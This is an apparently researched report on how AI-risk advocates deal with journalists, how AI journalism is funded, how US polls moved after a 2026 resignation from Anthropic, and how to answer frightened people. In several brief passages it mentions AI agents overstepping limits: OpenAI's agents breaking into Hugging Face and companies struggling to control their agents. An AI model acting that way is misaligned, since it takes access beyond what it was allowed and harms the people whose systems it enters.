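CEA and the guide recommend preparing one to three main points. An hour's conversation may become two sentences in the article, and details can get lost between the source, the reporter and the editors. The guide suggests finding a simple analogy for each point, repeating the point in different words and asking the reporter a question to check that it came across. Politicians answer briefly, then use a linking phrase to return to their message. This can work on live television, where time is short, but the guide says it is too uncooperative for an ordinary interview.

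It helps to know what the newsroom needs. Brett Neely, an editor who oversees AI coverage at the American public broadcaster NPR, describes this in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (2026). After Coxon's resignation, his team produced more explanatory pieces, including a basic conversation about why people fear for humanity and which of those fears are hyperbole. He also wants specific things happening now, not only "large, abstract, theoretical risks". One of his reporters found that the outside evaluators AI companies had promised to let in complained of too little time to test the models. An advocate who can explain a problem like that is useful to him even if he never quotes them on extinction.

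An old rule of media training is never to repeat an accusation while denying it. A commenter on CEA's advice had seen an otherwise favourable article whose subheading quoted a denial that effective altruism is a cult. By the same logic, "We're not doomsayers" is a poor answer for an advocate. The commenter also cited research suggesting that debunking a myth can make people believe it more. Psychologists who later looked for this effect have mostly failed to find it, but a colourful denial is still tempting to use as a headline.

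Many reporters will ask for the advocate's "p(doom)", slang for one's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A single figure leaves out the assumptions behind it. Suppose an advocate puts the chance of human extinction at 30% if companies keep racing and 4% if governments enforce strict limits, and considers the two futures equally likely. The overall chance is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4%, or 17%. The advocate could honestly give any of these three numbers, and a reader who sees only one can't tell whether it is the overall chance or assumes one of the two futures. The reader also won't know whether "doom" means extinction or something milder, or by what date.

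The condition should therefore be in the same short sentence as the number, as in "About 30% if the companies carry on like this", so that an editor can't easily cut one and keep the other. Someone who has never worked out a figure shouldn't invent one for the interview. They can say that nobody knows the number and explain why they think the risk is too high. Nobody has tested how readers respond to these answers.

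### Jan Kulveit in the Czech media

*Talking publicly about AI risk* (Kulveit, 2023) describes about a year of interviews with Czech newspapers, public radio, national television and popular podcasts. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, turned down most requests. He thought Czech was a good language to experiment in because a misunderstanding was unlikely to spread abroad.

He tried to explain the problem and answer questions instead of campaigning for a policy. One of his techniques was to find a smaller version of the problem, one that listeners already understood. Asked why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous system, he pointed to the New York Stock Exchange. Someone could shut it down in principle, but too many people would defend it, and AI could become just as hard to remove.

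When interviewers asked how AI would harm people, he avoided committing to one scenario, because listeners would look for a way to prevent that one and feel reassured. He said a chimpanzee can't imagine most of the ways a human could threaten it. He also preferred to talk about humanity losing control of the future rather than say "your kids will die". He doubted that terrified people would think clearly about a solution, and feared that a public obsession with doom would be easier to start than to control.

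Kulveit was mostly happy with the coverage. He found technology journalists reasonably well informed after ChatGPT came out, and a fair number of the people he spoke to privately admitted that they were worried themselves. But one headline he lists reads, in machine translation, "Will destroy us more likely than nuclear war, says scientist". A headline can use a frame that the source avoided throughout the interview.

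A commenter expected Kulveit to describe what his approach had achieved, but found mostly tactics and his reasons for believing in them. Kulveit thought the Czech debate was slightly more sensible than the English one and that his interviews might have helped. But he had no measure of how sensible either debate was and didn't compare Czech readers who had seen his interviews with those who hadn't.

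### Asking for a correction

The guide stresses preventing errors during the call because reporters and editors dislike correcting published articles. Editors are more likely to correct a wrong date, number or quotation, which they can check, than an unflattering emphasis. A good correction request is short and gives the sentence as printed, the correct version and the evidence for it. It goes first to the reporter and then to the editor. A recording settles an argument about a quotation, and the source can publish it if the newspaper refuses to make the correction, though that may do little good if far more people read the article than hear the recording.

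An interview may still have been worthwhile if the resulting article misdescribes how a language model works but accurately reports why its builders are worried. A correction is more important if the article changed the advocate's "might" to "will", because critics will quote the stronger claim for years.

### Employees and former employees

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they risk more by talking to journalists. Their employer can dismiss them for it, or sue them for breach of a confidentiality agreement even after they have left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Reporting by the news site Vox led OpenAI to drop the condition.

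Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who go to officials. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act shields someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not someone who tells a reporter. California's 2025 law on frontier AI companies protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but not to the press. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects some public disclosures of breaches of EU law, for instance when the whistleblower has good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. Much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. An employee with documents has good reason to talk to a lawyer before talking to a journalist.

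An agreement with a reporter covers less than many sources assume. It limits what the reporter may publish, so a source who also doesn't want the reporter to tell anyone about the conversation has to ask for that separately, although reporters usually take care to hide their sources, even from colleagues. Describing the source in the article as "someone who was in the room" is more convincing than "a person familiar with the matter", but it may narrow the possible sources from several hundred people to six.

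People who resign in public can plan the coverage by offering one outlet an exclusive under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. According to the guide, sources commonly give the chosen outlet a head start of 30 minutes to two hours. The Wall Street Journal's 18-minute lead over Coxon's own post looks like an ordinary arrangement of this kind, though *amuse* treats it as a sign of orchestration.

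### Paying for AI journalism

Some funders prefer training reporters to persuading them one at a time. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism began in 2022, and its *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme that combines three months of training with nine months in a newsroom such as those of Time or CBS News. *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* (Otoibhi, 2026) describes the center's grants of $1,000 to $20,000 to individual reporters for work on subjects including AI companies, military uses, jobs and China. The center says it has supported more than 50 journalists and that 42% of its former fellows have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, but it doesn't estimate how many would have found such jobs anyway.

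The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gets its money mostly from people who worry about AI. Manifund's database entry for the centre lists about $26 million in grants up to October 2026. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn gave 8%.

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), which reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas they regarded as intimidation. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, was one of Tarbell's funders. NBC added a disclosure. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of the grants in Manifund's database, but readers should still have known about it from the start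 because the institute took a side in the dispute.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a broader complaint. It reviewed articles by the 16 fellows of 2025, up from 7 the year before, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But anyone who covers AI writes about those subjects often, and the Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Its list of suspicious topics also includes cheating, bigoted chatbots and data centres' energy use, which worry people who don't fear extinction from AI as well as those who do.

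Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replies that host newsrooms have complete control over coverage and that neither the centre nor its donors direct it. Newsrooms that took fellows told Tani that their own editors supervised the work. Tani agrees that the fellows have produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic and some positive about AI. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, once took a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

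Even with a firewall between donors and stories, the choice of fellows could influence coverage. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, which the Tarbell Center posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and presented journalism as a way to lead public debate and draw attention to policy proposals. Recruits from that forum will probably take catastrophic risk more seriously than the average reporter. Critics and supporters are unlikely to agree on whether that is bias or expertise, because the answer depends largely on whether the risk is real.

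The sums have grown since then. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that Tarbell will spend that amount on newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, an NPR-licensed podcast by two former New York Times hosts, and that NPR receives another $250,000 separately. NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, examined the podcast's conflicts of interest in *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (NHPR, 2026). She notes that the hosts read advertisements for AI businesses and for 80,000 Hours, a careers service that encourages people to work on AI safety, and that one host's fiancé works at Anthropic. NPR's editors review only the excerpts for its own news programmes before release.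 Her column doesn't mention the Tarbell grant.

Technology companies' funding of journalism also draws complaints. The Pulitzer Center, which gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects, accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of promoting "extinction narratives" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026). Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreement to fund four local newsrooms run by Axios. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports a further $5 million and $3 million in technology credits for the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. OpenAI's money supports local news in general, whereas Tarbell pays for coverage of AI, so Tarbell's donors have a more direct interest in the resulting stories.

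## What heavy press coverage did to public opinion in 2026

AI risk became a mainstream news story in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. In his announcement on X on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as SmarterArticles recounts.

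CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, and his post on X drew more than 170 million views. According to Understanding AI, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction. Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues had looked at rural property as part of their contingency plans. The news reached most of the country within two weeks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

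### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

Others had given similar warnings when they left AI companies, but had drawn less notice. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders left OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril".

Noahpinion offers three possible reasons why Coxon's post spread so much further, but says it doesn't know which is right. AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and AI had perhaps become so much smarter that people everywhere were starting to worry. Understanding AI points to a summer of news about companies struggling to control their agents and to existing anger about data centres, but also says the message broke through "for whatever reason". Opponents such as *amuse* suspect that professional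 advocates arranged it. Hubinger's reply may also have helped, because a company can't easily dismiss a departing employee when a senior colleague agrees with him. Or Coxon may have been lucky in who shared the post first.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations, and one resignation isn't enough to show which is right. Someone with access to X's records could check how far similar posts spread over the summer. If the public had become readier to listen, other warnings about AI posted in August should also have spread unusually far. If Hubinger's reply or the Wall Street Journal's exclusive made the difference, only Coxon's should have. Until someone checks, advocates have little reason to expect another resignation to draw the same attention.

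### What pollsters asked about the end of humanity

Within a week, the London firm Public First was polling Americans for Politico. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Reuters/Ipsos asked a related question at the start of October, and CNA reported the results in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos followed with a poll a week later, and The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

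Two earlier polls can serve as a baseline: the Yahoo News/YouGov survey of October 2025 and a survey for the online magazine The Argument. Jain (2026) describes the second in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
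| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October 2026 | 3,526 voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
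| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Most of the swings in these polls come from how the questions were worded. SmarterArticles reports the Yahoo and Politico results and concludes that the September news "did move the numbers". But if the rise from 53% to 63% were a real change in opinion, the falls from 53% to 27% by June and from 73% to 33% within about two weeks of autumn would be real too, and opinion doesn't change that much that quickly.

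The polls differ mainly in how worried someone has to be to count as worried. The autumn polls agree much better if we count only the strongest answers. In Politico's poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% were *very* concerned, and in the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk. So roughly a third of Americans were seriously worried about extinction that autumn, and perhaps another third would say they were somewhat worried if asked.

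The other questions in a poll can also affect answers. ABC asked about extinction along with several other dangers. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%), and some may have judged extinction against those more immediate dangers.

Polls on milder questions found broad unease but little support for a permanent halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults questioned between 24 and 28 September thought the pace too quick. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried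 more about AI agents doing so on their own.

### A rise of three points

Reuters/Ipsos had been asking the same question since March: whether AI was having a positive or negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% called the effect negative in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. The August poll fell between the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so this is about as direct a comparison as the polls allow.

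The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The report doesn't give the August figure, so suppose it was the same. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.39 × 0.61/1277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 3 − 3.8 to 3 + 3.8, or from roughly −1 to +7 points. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two samples of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in eight.

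The August sample may have been larger, but even with 4,506 adults, the number Reuters/Ipsos questioned in October, the interval would reach down to about zero. Rounding adds uncertainty, because a published change from 36% to 39% could be a change of two to four points. Weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample resemble the population, usually widens the interval further.

The poll's stated margin of error of three points applies to a single percentage. The margin for a difference between two polls is about 1.4 times as large when the samples are equal in size, because both polls contain error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of three points, Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll.

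September's 39% was also the highest figure since March, but that is weak evidence that opinion shifted. If a pollster asks the same question seven times and opinion never changes, the last result still has a one in seven chance of being the highest.

The coverage may still have had an effect. The result is compatible with anything from no rise to a rise of five or six points in a month, which would be large. But it makes a ten-point swing very unlikely, even though most of the country had followed the news.

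### Questions that pollsters repeated

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on Americans' views of AI are rare, and that most surveys cover only one point in time. A few questions, however, were asked both before and after September 2026.

On the Reuters/Ipsos question, the most relevant in the table, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. If the earlier sample was about as large, a real change of more than two or three points would probably have shown. The fourteen months between the polls included the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. Concern could have fallen and then recovered in between, but it changed little overall. Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question also changed little between March and September, when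 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Reuters/Ipsos did find that the share of respondents who thought the US government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026, a larger change than sampling error can explain. The war with Iran and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon both took place in that period, and either could have contributed.

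Older poll series show that Americans were already growing more worried about AI before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. The March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, and its trend data show that the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% over the same period. Any comparison of public opinion before and after September 2026 therefore includes this existing trend. At the pace Gallup measured, eight points in a year, the trend alone would account for about two-thirds of a point of the August-to-September rise.

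### How high AI ranks among people's worries

Before the coverage, few voters treated AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off their list.

Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, which makes the question a good measure of salience. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, "advancement of computers/technology" drew less than 0.5% of answers from May to July 2026 and 1% in August and September. Government and poor leadership drew 30% in September, inflation 13% and immigration 10%. The technology category covers more than AI, and the change amounts to a handful of people in a sample of 1,000. Gallup began the September survey on the first of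 the month, a week before Coxon's post, so some respondents probably answered before the post appeared. His resignation didn't make AI a leading national worry that month, but a smaller rise in salience could easily have gone undetected.

Questions with a fixed list of answers are harder to use, because people can only pick what the pollster offers. SmarterArticles treats AI's absence from a list of 16 national worries that Gallup tested in March as a sign that people weren't worried about it, but Gallup hadn't offered AI as an option. Adding an option can also make an existing worry look new. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI entered the ten greatest American fears for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey, where AI's harm to politics came third and its harm to the economy seventh, but Chapman had never asked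 specifically about AI before. It also did its interviews in April, so the coverage in September can't explain the result.

In the midterm elections on 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The exit polls in CBS News (2026) had the same top two issues. AI came up in the campaign mostly through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. But voters could name several major factors, and about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. Someone who votes against a data centre may also be worried about electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence.

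Many people who worry about AI also feel they can't do anything about it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expected driverless trucks to take his job and mentioned *The Terminator* when asked about AI. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

### Whether opinion divided by party

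Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every poll that compared them on danger or pace, but the size of the gap depended on the question. The YouGov figures are from spring 2026, but the question was about technology in general. The Politico row groups people by their 2024 vote instead of their party.

| What people said | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
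| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | Spring 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Support stricter regulation of AI (Reuters/Ipsos) | October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |

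The three rows about the end of humanity come from different questions, so their gaps of 9, 11 and 16 points can't show that the country is splitting along party lines, just as 53% and 63% can't show a rise in fear. Politico's breakdown suggests that the size of the gap depends partly on which level of risk is counted. Equal shares of both camps (17%) thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and most of the gap came from people who saw a "significant" risk.

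In the ABC poll, 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. They said this while President Trump was telling his supporters that fears of extinction were a hoax, and voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Among Republicans who don't identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 50% disapproved of his handling of AI. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

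Neither party had won much trust on AI. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. The parties had been roughly level in April, with about half trusting neither, so the Democrats may have gained a little. But an AP-NORC poll in late September found the Democrats only two points ahead, 23% to 21%.

Comparing each party's answers to the same question before and after September would show whether opinion has polarised, and Reuters/Ipsos is well placed to do this. If its figure stayed at 62% because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so, that would strongly support critics who say publicity turns AI safety into a partisan cause. If neither party's answers changed, then neither Trump's dismissals nor Coxon's warning had much effect.

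### Whether the concern lasted

In the CBS exit poll in November, most voters still expected AI to do more harm than good. But most adults had told Quinnipiac much the same in March and September, so the result may only reflect the usual level of concern. Public First or Quinnipiac would have to repeat its question about human survival some months later to show whether September's worry faded.

The best precedent is 2023, when the pause letter and the CAIS statement drew attention to the same fear. In April of that year, soon after the letter, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, 43% were concerned. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36% in a sample of 1,110 adults, MarketingProfs reports. YouGov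 found that it rose again during 2025. Gallup's figures also fell and then rose, with 40% believing that AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

The ten-point fall in YouGov's series is far larger than sampling error would explain, though the two questions asked just before this one in April 2023 may have raised that month's figure. The first wave of publicity apparently left no lasting increase in fear. A wave driven by real incidents could last longer, since the companies will probably have more of them. Repeating the YouGov question in 2027 would provide a useful comparison at very little cost.

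### Coverage or incidents

Even if concern had clearly risen that September, advocates could not have told from the rise alone what caused it, because within a few weeks Americans could have read about the break-in, the mathematical breakthrough, Coxon's resignation, Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence, and the heads of the largest AI companies asking to slow down.

One way to measure the effect of coverage is to use a survey that was already under way when the news broke. This is better than comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't, because those who choose to read about AI danger were probably more worried to begin with. If a pollster asked 1,000 people the same questions in the days before 8 September and another 1,000 in the days after, the two groups should differ mainly in whether they could have heard of Coxon. That would separate the effect of his first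 few days of coverage from that of the July break-in, but not from that of the replies by politicians and executives, which followed almost at once. The method also works only if the people who answer early resemble those who answer late, which isn't always true.

It may not be possible to fully separate the effects of the break-in from those of the coverage. Most participants in Engagious's August sessions hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident a month after it happened, and they became more worried when told about it. Many other Americans probably first learned of it in September, from stories about Coxon. The incident had no effect on them until the resignation made it news, and the resignation might have persuaded few of them without an incident to point to. A randomised experiment could test this by showing one group an interview with Coxon, a second a plain account of the break-in,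 a third both and a control group neither. It would have been most informative in August, when hardly anyone had heard of either.

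## Answering fear, distress and anger

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, thought he could do nothing to control AI. Psychologists have studied this state of mind for seventy years. They have tested "fear appeals", messages that describe a serious threat to persuade people to act, on subjects such as smoking, vaccines and dangerous driving. Much of their disagreement is about what happens when a frightened audience sees nothing useful to do.

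### What frightening messages do

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three talks about tooth decay. The most frightening talk worried the students most but changed their habits least. On balance, 8% of its listeners moved towards the recommended dental care, compared with 36% of those who heard the mildest talk. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach found that anxious listeners react defensively by ceasing to pay attention, turning on the speaker, or forgetting and playing down what they heard.

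The best-known theory today is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes the two judgements that listeners make in this model:

1. They judge the threat: how likely it is to affect them, and how bad it would be. If it seems unlikely or minor, they lose interest.
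2. If the threat seems serious, they judge their efficacy: whether the recommended action works, and whether they could carry it out.

People who see a serious threat try to control the danger if they also see a workable response, for instance by getting vaccinated. If they see no workable response, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or rejecting the message. In this model, a poster about smoke alarms works well because anyone can buy a battery.

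Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, measured how well fear appeals work. Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that the strength of a fear appeal correlated with attitudes at about 0.14, intentions at about 0.11 and behaviour at about 0.15. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.29, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations.

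With groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), so Witte and Allen's 0.15 becomes about 0.30, close to the other analysis's 0.29. An effect of that size moves the average person to about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. This is a small shift, but it could be worth having in a campaign that reaches millions.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages with advice on how to avert the threat had about twice the effect (0.43) of messages without it (0.21). They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the claim that fear without efficacy produces avoidance. However, Witte and Allen had found that defensive reactions were greatest when strong fear was combined with weak efficacy.

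According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, Gerjo Kok and colleagues think fear appeals lead to the desired behaviour only in people with high self-efficacy, and many other researchers replied that this reading of the evidence was one-sided. A stricter 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Threat had an effect of 0.31 when efficacy was high and no significant effect when it was low, but very few experiments qualified.

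The dispute also leaves open whether changed attitudes lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that a flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations with a fear appeal than without one.

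### Why AI is a harder case

Health warnings that give no advice still reach people who know what to do, such as smokers who see only a diseased lung on the packet but know they could quit. The effect of 0.21 for messages without advice therefore comes largely from audiences who weren't helpless, and it may overstate the effect of an extinction warning on people who are helpless. No individual can avert a catastrophe caused by AI the way a smoker can quit. A letter to a legislator might help, but only if many other people write too, and the writer will probably never know whether it helped.

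Climate change is a closer comparison. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised the proportion of people willing to share information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a tedious screen task to have real trees planted. None of the interventions increased how much of the task people did, and several reduced it.

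So a frightening message can spread well without getting people to do anything harder than share it. That is a concern for advocates who judge a video by how often it is shared. The experiment doesn't show that fear prevents political action, though, because participants worked privately on a dull task to get trees planted, without the company and shared goal that a campaign group offers.

Advocates have come to similar conclusions without experiments. PauseAI tells campaigners that dread stops people from acting and that fatalism is comfortable, because someone without hope has no work to do. It wants them to point out that governments have already banned ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons, and that building superhuman AI takes scarce engineers and chips from a few suppliers. In Witte's model, these claims are more about whether the recommended action would work than about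 whether the listener could do anything to bring it about.

80,000 Hours offers advice for people who fear a catastrophe and can't change jobs. It suggests that they choose one action, such as talking candidly to friends, contacting a representative or correcting false claims online, and start this week. It also tells them that governments could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily if they made it a top priority, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the machines are in enormous buildings at known locations.

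### How many people are distressed

The autumn 2026 polls measured how concerned Americans were, but not whether they had stopped sleeping or given up making plans. Psychologists' questionnaires for "AI anxiety" mostly measure worries other than extinction. A widely used one by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang covers learning to use AI, losing a job to it, its misuse and unease about humanlike machines, so a translator who dreads unemployment could score high without ever having thought about extinction.

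Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) asked 300 respondents directly about existential anxiety, and 96% reported a fear of death connected with AI. When nearly everyone says yes, a questionnaire can't separate people who are seriously distressed from people who only agree that the idea is unpleasant.

Pollsters could learn more by asking people who fear AI whether their feelings about it harm their daily lives. Advocates would then know how often their audience needs help more than information. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) asked a similar question about climate change in a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and that more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

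### Replying to a frightened reader

Suppose a woman writes to a campaign group. She has slept badly for a month, ever since she watched an interview with Jacob Coxon. She checks the news about AI every night, and she wonders whether there is any point in saving for her daughter's education. A volunteer might answer like this:

> I'm sorry you're having such a hard time. Many people who know this subject well are frightened too, so you aren't being silly. Nobody knows how it will turn out. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least half put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5% or less, though some well-informed people put it much higher. On most of these estimates your daughter will probably need the money, so I think it's worth continuing to save. If you'd like to do something, you could write to your representative this week and then leave the news alone for the evening.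 A month of bad sleep is also a good reason to see a doctor, who can help whatever happens with AI.

The reply begins by accepting the fear as reasonable, an approach with some experimental support. Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti (2011) gave people stressful mental arithmetic and either accepted or dismissed their feelings about it. Those whose feelings were dismissed felt worse and had higher heart rates. Arithmetic in a laboratory is much less stressful than fearing for a child's life, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm of saying "don't be silly" than of how much comfort an apology gives.

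Next, the volunteer should explain the uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in a series of experiments that giving a numerical range only slightly reduced people's trust in a figure and its source. They didn't study whether honesty about uncertainty calms anyone, but the volunteer has to be honest about it anyway, because it would be false to claim certainty. An advocate who expects extinction can say so if asked, but should add that most researchers don't. The advice about saving follows from the numbers, because if the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the family will still have bills to pay.

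The volunteer doesn't tell her that everything will be fine. That would be untrue, and she could disprove it by reading about the Hugging Face break-in. Therapists who treat health anxiety also avoid reassurance, because it brings relief for a few hours before the patient needs more, and the habit of asking keeps the worry going. Her nightly news checks may keep her worry going in the same way.

The suggested action is deliberately small. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and other young adults and found that anxiety about climate change was associated with symptoms of depression, but less strongly among those who took part in collective action. The association was not weaker among those who took individual action, such as recycling. Because this was a single survey, it may only show that people who are less depressed find it easier to join a group. If collective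 action does help, then once she is sleeping again, inviting her to a local meeting would be better than suggesting she write a letter alone.

Some advice written for volunteers would be bad for a woman who is already too frightened to sleep. 80,000 Hours recommends posting repeatedly on social media, which would keep her on her phone at night. It also tells readers who haven't spent a day contacting all their representatives that they are "absolutely not out of useful things to do". PauseAI wants campaigners to make individuals feel responsible, on the grounds that "there are no adults in the room right now". Someone with energy to spare may find this bracing, and fear does lead some people to change careers, but she would take it to mean that her family's survival depends on her.

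The last step, suggesting professional help, has the best evidence. Many trials show that cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to test and manage their worries, reduces anxiety, although few if any of the patients were afraid of AI. A volunteer doesn't need to make a diagnosis, and can suggest a doctor whenever fear lasts for weeks and interferes with sleep, work or eating. If someone mentions suicide, the volunteer should drop the subject of AI and immediately give them the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or 116 123 (Samaritans) in the United Kingdom.

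### Dismissal and ridicule

Some people laugh at warnings. Janis and Feshbach would have seen this as a defence against anxiety, and the claim that people avoid reminders of death suggests the same explanation. 80,000 Hours attributes most false ideas about AI to honest mistakes and some to psychological defences. Advocates should be slow to assume that someone is being defensive, because people also laugh at claims they find absurd, and any disagreement could be dismissed as a defence.

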